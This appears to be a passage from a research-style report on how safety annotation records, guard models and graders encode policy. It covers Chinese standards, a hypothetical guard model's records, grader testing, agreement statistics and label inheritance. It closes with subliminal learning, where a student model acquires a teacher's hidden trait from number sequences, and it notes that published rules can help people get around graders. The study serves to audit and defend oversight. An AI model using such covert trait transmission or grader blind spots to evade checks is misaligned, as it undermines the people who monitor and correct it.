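In China, the state regulates annotation records and also writes part of the policy. The draft standard on annotation, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), became final in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It requires whoever organises the annotation to write separate rules for safety data, with examples. An arbitrator settles disagreements and keeps a record of the decisions. For every corrected label, the organiser must log the old and new versions, who made each one and when. After a major change to the rules, annotators must retrain and pass a new test.

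These requirements cover several of the ten records, including some that Western developers rarely mention in public. They don't cover annotators' demographics, or the base model and threshold of a grader that learns from the labels. The final text also lets the arbitrator discard a disputed item, while CNCERT/CC's draft only provided for returning it to the annotators. Discarding such items would remove many borderline cases.

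The organiser shows its rules to assessors, who check them against the standard, but doesn't have to publish them. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists what a service must disclose to the public or its users. The list includes the service's limitations and a summary of its models and algorithms, but not its annotation rules.

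The companion standard also lists 31 risks that safety annotation rules should cover. Many could also appear in an American company's policy, such as gender discrimination, promotion of violence and invasion of privacy. Others concern harm to the state, such as incitement to subvert state power and harming the national image. A grader trained on labels that follow this list could mark criticism of the government unsafe, and an auditor would find that the annotators had applied the rules correctly. Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group, both from corporate groups that make guard models, helped draft the two standards.

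Under the annotation standard, a reviewer could well reject the response from the chatbot that changes the subject. The standard's safety rules must show annotators how to write responses to risky prompts that avoid the risk and give positive guidance. Reviewers then check that the response deals safely and reasonably with the risky content, which merely changing the subject doesn't do. In one of the standard's examples, a user asks about building a perpetual motion machine. The good response explains that such a machine is physically impossible, while the bad one gives design steps. By that reasoning, the chatbot that responded warmly to a user who believed the Earth was flat would also have failed.

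It is unclear how strictly anyone enforces these requirements. The prefix "GB/T" marks both standards as recommended, not mandatory, although the companion standard is meant to support the official registration of services that can influence public opinion. The drafters also sharply lowered at least one target. The draft called for safety data to make up at least 30% of the annotations for fine-tuning, while the final version recommends at least 3% of all annotations.

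### Reasons to withhold records

A developer may have good reason not to publish everything, because a few personal details can identify someone in a small pool. *Aegis2.0* had 12 annotators. If only one person in a pool of that size were a woman over 60, publishing ages and genders next to the votes would let her colleagues see how she voted on every political conversation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who want more demographic reporting, also warn against collecting sensitive details that a project doesn't need. A developer can publish totals for each trait and give an auditor the votes with code numbers in place of names.

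Keeping some records means annotators have to read more abuse. Measuring agreement, for example, requires several people to label the same item. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) accepts this as a reason not to calculate agreement for a language, but recommends including a sentence that explains why and says how the labels were checked instead. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether agreement was left out to protect annotators or through neglect.

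Publishing detailed rules can also help people get around them. A burglar could get past Surge's rule on office buildings by changing one word. The danger depends on the topic. Publishing the exact line between acceptable and unacceptable chemistry questions could help someone make a weapon, but publishing a rule on changing the subject would help almost nobody do harm. For dangerous topics, a developer can publish the general rule and keep the examples and the threshold confidential.

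Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the rules themselves. OpenAI has put its Model Spec in the public domain, and IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index. IBM's example may not persuade everybody, because it sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclose more than those that sell to consumers. Secrecy makes more sense for screening-test answers, which candidates could memorise, and for labelled conversations that cost a lot to collect.

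These are all reasons to limit who sees a record, but a developer can still show it to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. The risk is that private disclosure will replace public disclosure. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. This doesn't reach the users whose messages a grader blocks, so they can't dispute the rule it applied.

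### An example record

The record below is for an invented guard model, Lantern 2, which checks a chatbot's replies for hateful content. The last column shows which entries the developer publishes and which only an auditor sees.

| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Version 1.0, 2 March 2026. Version 1.1, 30 March, adds "Changing the subject is not a violation" | Public |
| Labels by version | 9,000 conversations under 1.0, of which 410 contain a change of subject. Annotators relabelled 260 of these under 1.1. Another 15,000 conversations under 1.1 only | Public |
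| Questions | 37 from annotators. The vendor's supervisor answered 31 and the developer 6 | Number public, text to auditor |
| Pool | 46 people: 30 in the United States, 16 in India. Totals by age and gender | Totals public, combinations to auditor |
| Screening | 71 candidates. Pass mark: 75% agreement with three policy employees on 40 items | Method public, answers to auditor |
| Votes | Three per conversation. All safe: 15,600. One of three unsafe: 3,900. Two of three unsafe: 2,100. All unsafe: 2,400 | Totals public, individual votes to auditor |
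| Aggregation rule | Majority | Public |
| Adjudication | One policy employee reviewed 500 of the 6,000 split conversations and changed 85 labels, 71 of them to "safe". She reviewed 500 unanimous ones and changed 9 | Totals public, log to auditor |
| Base model | Open model with 8 billion parameters; exact name, version and download date | Public |
| Labelling models | None gave labels. One selected the conversations for annotators to read | Name public, prompt to auditor |
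| Threshold | 0.50 until 1 September 2026, then 0.40. A safety engineer changed it after customer complaints | Auditor |
| Responsible person | Name and role of the employee who approved the release | Role public, name to auditor |

Even the public part lets readers check how much the developer's choice of voting rule mattered. Before adjudication, the majority rule labelled 4,500 conversations unsafe, or about 19%. The vote totals show that requiring only one flag would have labelled 8,400 unsafe (35%), and requiring a unanimous vote would have labelled 2,400 (10%).

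The adjudication entry shows that the labels on split conversations follow two different policies. The adjudicator changed 17% of the labels she reviewed, while the 5,500 she never saw still follow the majority's view. If her sample was random, she would probably have changed about 935 of those. Since most of her changes were towards "safe", a second adjudicator should rule on a sample of the cases she reviewed.

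An auditor would want to read the supervisor's 31 answers first, because the vendor may have settled more cases there than the developer did in the guidelines. The auditor would also want to check the change of threshold, because the grader may now block changes of subject, which the policy employees had decided to allow five months earlier.

The most obvious mistake is in the second row. Of the 410 early conversations with a change of subject, 150 still have labels from before the rule existed. They make up under 1% of the dataset, but they could be a large share of the examples from which Lantern 2 learned how to treat replies that change the subject. If each label has a date, the developer can find all 150 and send them back to the annotators in an afternoon.

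## Testing which policy a grader enforces

Lantern 2's developer can get the 150 outdated labels corrected, but still won't know what the grader learned from them. An overall accuracy score won't help much, because a grader can score 98% on a test of 1,000 replies while misjudging all 20 that change the subject. The developer has to look at the replies on which the old and new rules disagree.

### Cases on which policies disagree

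The test starts with a list of policies that the grader could plausibly have learned. For hateful content, these are four candidates:

- Added content: a reply is unsafe only if it adds to the hatred or agrees with it, as in the rewritten guideline.
- Silence as acceptance: a reply is also unsafe if it lets a hateful remark pass.
- Whole conversation: the verdict is "unsafe" if either the user or the chatbot is hateful.
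- Vocabulary: a reply is unsafe if it contains a slur.

The developer then writes cases that separate these policies and records what each one predicts.

| Case | Added content | Silence as acceptance | Whole conversation | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful remark, then "Do you want to talk about something else?" | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Hateful remark, then a rebuttal | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
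| Remark with a slur, then a rebuttal that quotes the slur | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Hateful remark, then "Fair point. Seen any good films lately?" | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Harmless question, then a polite claim that some group is inferior | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Harmless question, then a harmless answer | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Each column is different, so a grader's pattern of verdicts can indicate which policy it enforces. The last row distinguishes a grader that judges the whole conversation from one that flags everything.

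The predictions have to come before the results, since it is easy to find a policy that fits verdicts that are already known. Two people should fill in the table separately. If they disagree about what a policy predicts, the policy is unclear, and their disagreement is not evidence of a fault in the grader.

Working out a policy's consequences case by case can bring a grader closer to human labels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, had Tencent's model Hy3 write a separate rubric for every test prompt, listing the exemptions and the harms that a reply could cause. With these rubrics, Hy3 matched 95% of 236 human labels, compared with 87% when it had only a generic safety prompt. Giving it the written policy for the whole category of harm left the match at 87%. But because Hy3 wrote the rubrics, it made some of the policy decisions in place of the people who wrote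 the policy.

Each row needs many versions, perhaps 20, with different groups, insults and tones, because a single odd phrase can determine the verdict. The developer runs them all through the grader with the exact model version, prompt and threshold it will use in deployment, and saves the probabilities as well as the verdicts. Real results won't fit the policies neatly. If a grader flags 12 of 20 changes of subject, it isn't following any of the four policies consistently, and somebody has to read those 12 and work out what they have in common.

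### Both kinds of error

A grader can flag replies that the policy allows or pass replies that it forbids, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show the balance between these errors. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested guard models on about 35,000 responses to Chinese questions that the researchers had rewritten in various ways, for instance as acrostics.

| Guard model | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Accuracy |
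|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 82.1% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% |

The two models catch the same share of unsafe responses, but PolyGuard also blocks most of the safe ones. Llama Guard's figures imply that about 20% of the responses were unsafe, so a grader that never flagged anything would have been right about 80% of the time, only slightly below Llama Guard's 82%.

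The mix of safe and unsafe material in a test can also determine which setting looks better. In the same study, a stricter setting that counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe raised the share of unsafe responses it caught from 45% to 60%, and the share of safe ones it flagged from 7% to 15%. If one response in five is unsafe, the looser setting is right about 84% of the time and the stricter one about 80%. On the 236 responses in *Beyond Binary Labels*, the stricter setting did better, by 87% to 81%.

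Published error rates need checking because researchers divide by different totals. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with safety experts on 270 responses and concluded that the judge is rarely too strict. It reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, but both are shares of all 270 responses. The paper's other numbers imply that the experts considered only about 75 responses safe. The judge flagged ten of those, or about 13%, and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones, so it made both errors at about the same rate.

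*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) is a better study to copy. Two people labelled 185 responses without seeing which system had written them or what the automatic judges had decided. The paper reports each type of error separately. One judge flagged six responses that people considered safe and the other flagged seven, and each missed one that people considered unsafe.

### Changing the rule and running the cases again

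If a grader reads its policy as input, the developer can run the same cases under an old and a new policy and measure its steerability. Suppose the new policy should change 30 of 200 verdicts, or 15%, and the grader changes 10, or 5%. The shortfall could be bad luck in the choice of cases, so the developer needs a range for the share of verdicts the grader would change over many similar cases. One standard formula for a 95% interval is

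(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.05), n is the number of cases (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%, which excludes 15%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But the formula assumes that the cases are independent, and 200 cases made by swapping names in ten templates contain much less information than 200 independent ones.

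The total also doesn't reveal whether the grader changed the right verdicts. Suppose the ten changes break down like this:

| | Grader changed its verdict | Grader kept its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New policy requires a different verdict (30 cases) | 8 | 22 |
| Both policies require the same verdict (170 cases) | 2 | 168 |

The grader made 8 of the 30 required changes, or 27%, with an interval from 14% to 44%. The other two changes it made could be corrections of earlier mistakes or new mistakes.

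The developer should also check the 22 verdicts that stayed the same. If six of them were wrong under the old policy, they already matched the new one and did not need to change. The grader would then have made 8 of 24 necessary changes, which is a third rather than 27%, but still poor.

### Why high agreement with people proves little

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the memory had made an agent's answer unsafe. On 855 cases, the judge agreed with a human annotator 90.6% of the time, but 80 of the 161 cases it flagged were false alarms. The annotator found only 81 cases of this harm, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed 90.5% of the time.

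Agreement can also be high when the remaining disagreements follow a clear pattern. The best-known example is a 2024 study by Movva and colleagues of GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average DICES annotator rating, higher than most individual annotators but lower than the average of three random annotators, at 0.72. When the researchers split all the annotators into two random halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95, so the overall average was stable and noise in the human labels doesn't fully explain GPT-4's departures from it.

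GPT-4 and the majority agreed on about 86% of conversations and gave opposite verdicts on 48. Of those 48 disagreements, 32 followed two patterns. GPT-4 was more lenient about harmless-looking advice (17 conversations) and stricter about biased remarks that the chatbot made or failed to denounce (15). A developer who saw only the 86% agreement rate would not have known that GPT-4 followed a different rule from the majority in the case of the chatbot that changes the subject.

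#### Overturned verdicts

Another way to check a judge is to have people label the responses it judged and count how many of its verdicts they disagree with. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-4o in *Dialectics of Alignment*. Three people each labelled the same 152 responses, 76 that GPT-4o had called unsafe and 76 that it had called safe.

| | Unsafe verdicts overturned | Safe verdicts overturned |
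|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 7 of 76 | 1 of 76 |
| Annotator 2 | 5 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Annotator 3 | 15 of 76 | 3 of 76 |
| Average given in the paper | 11.33% | 1.67% |

The individual counts actually average 11.8% and 1.75%, a trivial difference. The gap between annotators matters more, since one overturned three times as many unsafe verdicts as another. All three annotators were among the paper's authors, so they are a narrow sample of human opinion.

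Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is stricter than people. This holds for their sample, in which half the verdicts were "unsafe" by design, but it may not hold elsewhere. Suppose GPT-4o judges 1,000 responses and calls 92 of them unsafe, roughly the rate it gave the paper's best model. At the overturn rates above, people would change about 11 of the 92 to "safe" and about 16 of the other 908 to "unsafe", so they would count slightly more unsafe responses than GPT-4o did. The changes balance when about 13% of GPT-4o's verdicts are "unsafe", and below that GPT-4o is more lenient than people overall. The 13% is very rough because it relies on only four overturned safe verdicts, but whether a judge is stricter or more lenient than people depends on what it is judging.

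#### Which people, and which other graders

"Agreement with people" can also mean agreement with one person. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 responses and disagreed on 29. The final labels for those 29 all followed the same designated annotator, so that person's standard became the human standard for the disputed responses.

A developer also can't replace people with a second grader. The same study found ten harmful responses that a safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also checked these responses, and both caught only the same one. Some of the ten may reflect a strict annotator more than a mistake by the judges. But if they are mistakes, comparing these models with each other would have uncovered almost none of them.

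#### Agreement by group

The last step is to use the individual votes to compare the grader's verdicts with those of each annotator group separately. A grader could match the majority well because it matches the largest group, while missing the other groups' objections.

Movva and colleagues compared GPT-4 with each of the ten race-gender groups in DICES and found no significant differences in how closely it followed them. They did not take this as evidence of equal treatment. To estimate the effect of chance, they shuffled the annotators' demographic labels 5,000 times. For a random group the same size as the group of Latina women, the correlation with GPT-4 could fall anywhere from 0.44 to 0.64, so the test could have missed a sizable real gap. The sample of 350 conversations and 112 annotators was too small to establish whether GPT-4 follows some groups more closely than others.

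A developer with a limited budget will have the same problem. If a grader agrees with a group on 80% of 200 cases, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 85%, even before accounting for the small number of people in the group. It is probably better to recruit more people from a few groups and show them cases where there is some reason to expect a split, such as the lynching-tree reply, than to compare ten groups on everything.

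### Annotator Policy Models

Prepared cases can only distinguish between policies that somebody has thought of. To find other candidates, researchers can use Annotator Policy Models, the readable models of individual annotators that Oesterling and colleagues introduced in May 2026.

GPT-4o generated a list of concepts for BeaverTails, which the researchers cut to 483 by removing near-duplicates and merging related entries (bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition"). Software then marks which concepts are present in each text, usually about ten. The marks are meant to be purely factual. Two annotators' models start from the same marks, so if the models differ on a text that mentions a gun, the difference should come from how the annotators judge weapons, not from whether one of them noticed the gun.

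The researchers fitted two kinds of model to each annotator's labels. One gives every concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the weights of the concepts present reach a threshold. The other is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and predicts "unsafe" when any rule applies.

To test whether this recovers a real policy, the researchers invented two annotators. "Alice" was GPT-4o instructed to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob" was GPT-4o instructed to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the concepts that appeared only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's were all about weapons. The test was easy because the two policies differed over entire subjects and the vocabulary had many words for both. A disagreement over whether changing the subject is safe would be much harder to find.

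They also tested whether the models identify the causes of annotators' verdicts. GPT-4o edited texts that an annotator had called unsafe, removing the concepts that led to that verdict according to the annotator's model. The annotator then judged the edited texts, and the verdicts matched the model's predictions for most of them. Some edits were useless because GPT-4o had only added a note that the content was fictional.

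#### Accuracy

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of over 80% on language models' labels. That holds for at most three of the five models on BeaverTails, where the test covered only drugs and weapons, and for none of them on the second dataset, WildGuardMix. These are the results for the version with rules:

| Source of the labels | BeaverTails: accuracy | BeaverTails: unsafe labels predicted | WildGuardMix: accuracy | WildGuardMix: unsafe labels predicted |
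|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| The dataset's own labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

The results are weakest in the columns for unsafe labels, where the rules for Qwen3-4B account for fewer than half of the BeaverTails responses that the model labels unsafe. The absence of a rule is therefore almost no evidence that the annotator would allow something, though a rule that does appear is a useful clue.

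#### Findings from DICES

For DICES, the researchers built a separate vocabulary that also described what the user and the chatbot were doing, with concepts such as "model: asks a follow-up question". Topics alone can't distinguish a hateful user from a hateful chatbot. The researchers fitted a list of rules to each of the 123 people's labels and another to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that were in a person's list but not in the experts'.

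These rules showed which annotators had judged the user's message, which had objected to changes of subject, and which had objected to follow-up questions. A simple count of disagreements would not have distinguished these three patterns.

A rule can predict a label without capturing the annotator's reason for it. One rule, found among college-educated annotators but not among those with less education, combined false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user who is considering some action, and a chatbot that refuses to help. In the conversation it matched, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators may well have objected to medical advice, but the rule doesn't mention medicine, and the chatbot hadn't refused to help. With only 350 conversations, some rules will fit by chance. The researchers checked the stability of the groups' models by refitting them on 1,000 random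 samples, but they tested the weighted version, while the three patterns come from individuals' rules.

Two lists of rules can also look different but produce the same verdicts, so the researchers checked whether a group's distinctive rules applied to the conversations on which the groups had disagreed. Those rules mostly did, though less so for White annotators.

#### Turning the method on a grader

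The method needs only an annotator's labels, and the researchers had already used it on language models, so a developer can treat a grader as one more annotator. A grader can also label thousands more replies cheaply, which removes the problem of small samples.

The developer would run the grader on replies that people have already labelled, then fit one model to the policy experts' labels, one to the annotators' final labels and one to the grader's verdicts. Suppose the rule "user: makes a hateful remark AND model: changes the subject" appears in the grader's model. If it is in the annotators' model but not the experts', the grader probably learned it from the labels. If it is only in the grader's model, the base model is a more likely source. Either way, the rule is still a guess, and the developer should confirm it with matched cases in which only the reply changes.

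### Finding principles in preference data

Reward models learn from choices between two responses. Other methods can look for the principles behind those choices without starting from a fixed list of principles, unlike the study by Buyl's team, which used one.

In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) give a language model a pair of responses and the annotator's choice, and ask it to propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the other pairs, and the researchers keep those that agree with the annotators more often than not. Finally, a model tries to reconstruct the annotators' choices using only the list of principles.

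The reconstruction is a stronger test when the annotators' preferences are unusual. The researchers reversed every choice in a public dataset, so that the worse response always won. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without any principles and 66% with the extracted principles. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same list, so a reconstruction can fail because the model applies the principles poorly. On the original choices, GPT-4o agreed about equally often with and without the list, so its agreement there is weak evidence that the annotators were following those principles.

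The researchers also say that the resulting list is incomplete and that a different list could fit as well. For safety, the biggest gap comes from a default setting that discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. Of Lantern 2's first 9,000 conversations, 410 (under 5%) contained a change of subject, so this setting would have discarded a principle about changing the subject, however strongly the annotators felt about it.

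In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first identify how responses differ, without using the annotators' choices. A program called a sparse autoencoder reduces the difference between each pair of responses to about four features out of a possible 32. One language model describes each feature in words, and another checks the description on new pairs. A statistical model then uses the annotators' choices to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

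This order separates what a dataset could show from what it does show. If no pair contains a change of subject, no analysis of the choices can show what annotators think of changing the subject, and a developer can check for such pairs before paying for any labels. These are some results from two of the seven datasets. LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning | Share of pairs with the feature |
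|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14% | 9% |

A developer who pooled the two datasets would train one reward model on opposite policies about refusal. The researchers relabeled LMArena examples in which annotators had voted against refusing. Safety on a standard test improved by 37% with no loss of general performance, but the relabeling also replaced the voters' policy with the researchers' own.

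The first two rows suggest opposite judgments of the chatbot that changes the subject. HH-RLHF's annotators disliked deflection in general, but they also disliked engagement with harmful requests. Neither average predicts which response they would choose after a hateful remark. The method is particularly weak here because it compares responses without the user's message, so it can't distinguish deflecting a hateful remark from deflecting a recipe question. It also finds only correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. Its features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so they leave about a third of what such a model can learn from the annotators' choices unexplained.

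A developer can apply the same analysis to a reward model by replacing the annotators' choices with the reward model's and comparing the two sets of results. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* did something similar for prompted judges and found that sparse autoencoders gave much more interpretable features than the alternatives tested.

Unlike these methods, the one in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) asks annotators whether the explanation is right. After each choice, the software displays a plain sentence stating what a preference model would infer from it, and the person can confirm, remove or change the inference. In experiments with about 450 people each on moral dilemmas and films, these corrections could improve predictions of later choices. An annotator who preferred a change of subject could use this method to record why.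 It isn't ready for that use, though. Its 15 dimensions for chatbot responses captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines, and the experiments with people didn't cover chatbot responses.

### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone can download Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard, run the six kinds of case and fit a policy model to the verdicts. If a company offers its grader only as an online service, outsiders can still send it cases, but they may not see the probabilities or learn when the threshold changes. They usually can't access the reward models that companies use in training. They can study the replies of a chatbot trained with one, but those also reflect the starting model, the helpfulness score and the rest of its training.

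Public datasets partly help, since anyone can look for principles in HH-RLHF without access to a grader. But the written policy may still be unavailable. Movva and colleagues point out that the DICES team didn't release its annotation guidelines in full, so outsiders can't be sure which of the annotators' unusual verdicts broke the rules.

Two recent arrangements give selected outsiders more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential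 information and ask for delays.

Neither employee-like access nor an agreed scope guarantees that an assessor will examine graders or annotation guidelines. At OpenAI, whether an assessor examines them depends on what each scope includes. At Anthropic, METR's staff could presumably ask to see them, but even employees may not have access to a vendor's files. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the list of approved websites that a vendor had written for its training data, and an assessor with the same access as its employees might not have found it either.

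An assessor could learn a lot without copying any of the company's material. The assessor would write the cases and predictions in private, watch the company run the cases through the grader, and publish the error rates for each candidate policy. The company could keep its threshold and weights secret. The assessor would still need the guidelines and the individual votes to work out whether an unexpected rule came from the written policy, the annotators or the base model.

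## Deciding what the next generation of graders inherits

A developer who replaces a grader seldom starts from nothing, because good labels are expensive and the old ones already exist. An old policy can reach the new grader in at least five ways:

- The developer reuses old labels, which follow whatever guidelines annotators had at the time.
- The old grader labels new examples, so its verdicts become training data.
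- The developer keeps the old taxonomy, the list of harm categories, and nobody collects examples of a harm that isn't on it.
- The new grader starts from a base model that has already learned a view of what is unsafe.
- The developer chooses between candidate graders by their scores on a benchmark whose labels follow the old policy.

Inheriting an old policy is not wrong in itself, since the policy may be a good one. It becomes policy lock-in when the policy persists only because nobody has re-examined it.

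### The history of WildGuardMix's labels

WildGuardMix is one of the popular safety datasets that come without detailed guidelines, but outsiders can partly trace how it was made. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildGuard* how they built its 92,000 examples. GPT-4 labelled tens of thousands of those meant for training. The researchers asked it whether an assistant should answer the user's request "according to reasonable AI assistant policies", but they didn't list any policies, so GPT-4 decided what was reasonable. They had also tried adding guidelines, but the short version gave the best results overall. The OpenAI Moderation API, a ready-made content classifier, labelled another 1,888 prompts from real conversations.

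People then checked 500 of GPT-4's labels. They agreed with 92% of its labels for requests and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for whether a response was harmful. Some of that gap must be ordinary disagreement among people, because when three people each labelled the 1,725 exchanges in the dataset's test portion, WildGuardTest, their Fleiss' kappa for harmful responses was only 0.50.

The instructions for WildGuardTest nearly settle how to label the chatbot that changes the subject. Annotators had to judge the response without letting the user's message affect their answer, and to count steering the conversation away as a refusal. Changing the subject is then a harmless refusal, and anyone who reuses the test adopts that decision. The training labels may differ, because GPT-4 tended to be stricter than people about replies that let a biased remark pass.

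In August 2026 a Brazilian team reused WildGuardMix to build classifiers small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*). They collected about 97,000 prompts from WildGuardMix and 23 other public datasets, had Meta's Llama Guard 3 label them all, and trained several small models to reproduce those labels. They used the datasets' original labels only as a check. Llama Guard 3's labels thus replaced GPT-4's in the training data, although GPT-4 had helped to write or select many of the prompts.

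The students inherited at least one trait that nobody had chosen. Llama Guard 3 almost never names more than one kind of harm. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the commercially usable data had two categories. One student, a small Qwen model that writes its verdict as text, never named two categories on the whole benchmark. Students that score each category separately named two in 4.5 to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts, so a student's design affects what it inherits.

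The paper calls the teacher "a ceiling", but the students were not exact copies.

| Model | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen student | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 77.1% | 10.3% |

Every model did badly on harmful advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition of the category, because models of very different sizes failed on it. However, every model they compared was either a version of Llama Guard 3 or a student of its larger version, so the failure could also come from that common source. Their category was also broader than Llama Guard 3's "specialized advice", and the teacher could answer only in its own codes, so the training data had few or no correct labels for some of the harms the new policy covered.

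The team did avoid using Llama Guard 3 to label the benchmark, because the scores would then have measured agreement with Llama Guard 3. It took the labels from older public test sets instead and translated their categories into its own. Nobody has checked that translation against independent human judgment.

### One taxonomy in two guard models

Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* takes its 28 built-in categories from S-Eval, an existing safety benchmark. Its developers say that creating their own taxonomy could have introduced new biases and inconsistencies. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba and two universities, also follows S-Eval but lists only 25 categories. The three missing categories all concern minors. The two teams may have used different versions of S-Eval, but whatever the reason, saying that a grader follows S-Eval doesn't fully specify its policy.

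A taxonomy can also omit behavior that a developer considers unsafe. The hate speech section of S-Eval has four categories: abusive language, defamation, threats and cyberbullying. None clearly covers a chatbot that fails to object to a hateful remark. A developer who considers silence a form of acceptance would have to add a category and collect examples for it.

For *YuFeng-XGuard*, the developers used large models to relabel data from many public sources, and some new labels reversed the original verdict. The developers removed a portion of these reversals, which they put at about 10% of the data, to make the training set more consistent. But a reversal may mark a place where the old and new policies differ, and removing it takes away an example that could teach the grader the difference. The developers also translated BeaverTails into other languages and kept its original labels, dropping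 translations whose labels no longer seemed to match. One old English label can therefore appear many times in the new data.

Wang and colleagues kept the verdicts in their source data and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write a justification for each one under the new policy. They discarded examples whose justification didn't apply the policy properly or support the verdict. This could remove some outdated verdicts, but a capable model can often find a plausible argument for a verdict it has been told is correct, which would make an old verdict look as if it came from the new policy.

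### Benchmarks that reward the old policy

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark for guard models in partnership with NVIDIA. One of the benchmark's three test sets is WildGuardTest, so decisions its annotators made in 2024 still affect how new guard models rank.

Suppose a developer's new policy would reverse 5% of the labels in such a test. A grader that followed the new policy perfectly would score 95%, while one that followed the old policy but made random mistakes on 3% of the examples would score 97%. A developer who chose the higher-scoring grader would keep the old policy without discussing it.

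Scores can also favour a model whose training data came from the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each reply to 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of replies, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another. Suppose a copy wins 62% of comparisons when the judge is its own teacher, the model that wrote its training replies, and 38% when the judge is the other copy's teacher. Its average is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 24% above that average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two copies being compared.

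The next table gives the scores for copies of Mistral 7B that learned from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's replies | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The preference therefore survived an extra generation almost intact. But when GPT-4o was paired with Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero, so the effect depends heavily on which models are paired. Much of the effect also came from style. In a later test, rewriting the replies to remove stylistic features cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

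The study gives a direct reason not to use one model both to write training data and to judge the result, but it tested general answer quality, not safety verdicts. The closest parallel to training on a grader's choices is an experiment in which the large models only picked the better of two replies. The leakage score in that experiment was 5.2%, much lower than when the student models imitated whole replies.

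### Hidden traits and feedback loops

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger form of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A teacher model is told something like "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model. Another team found it in a Gemma model.

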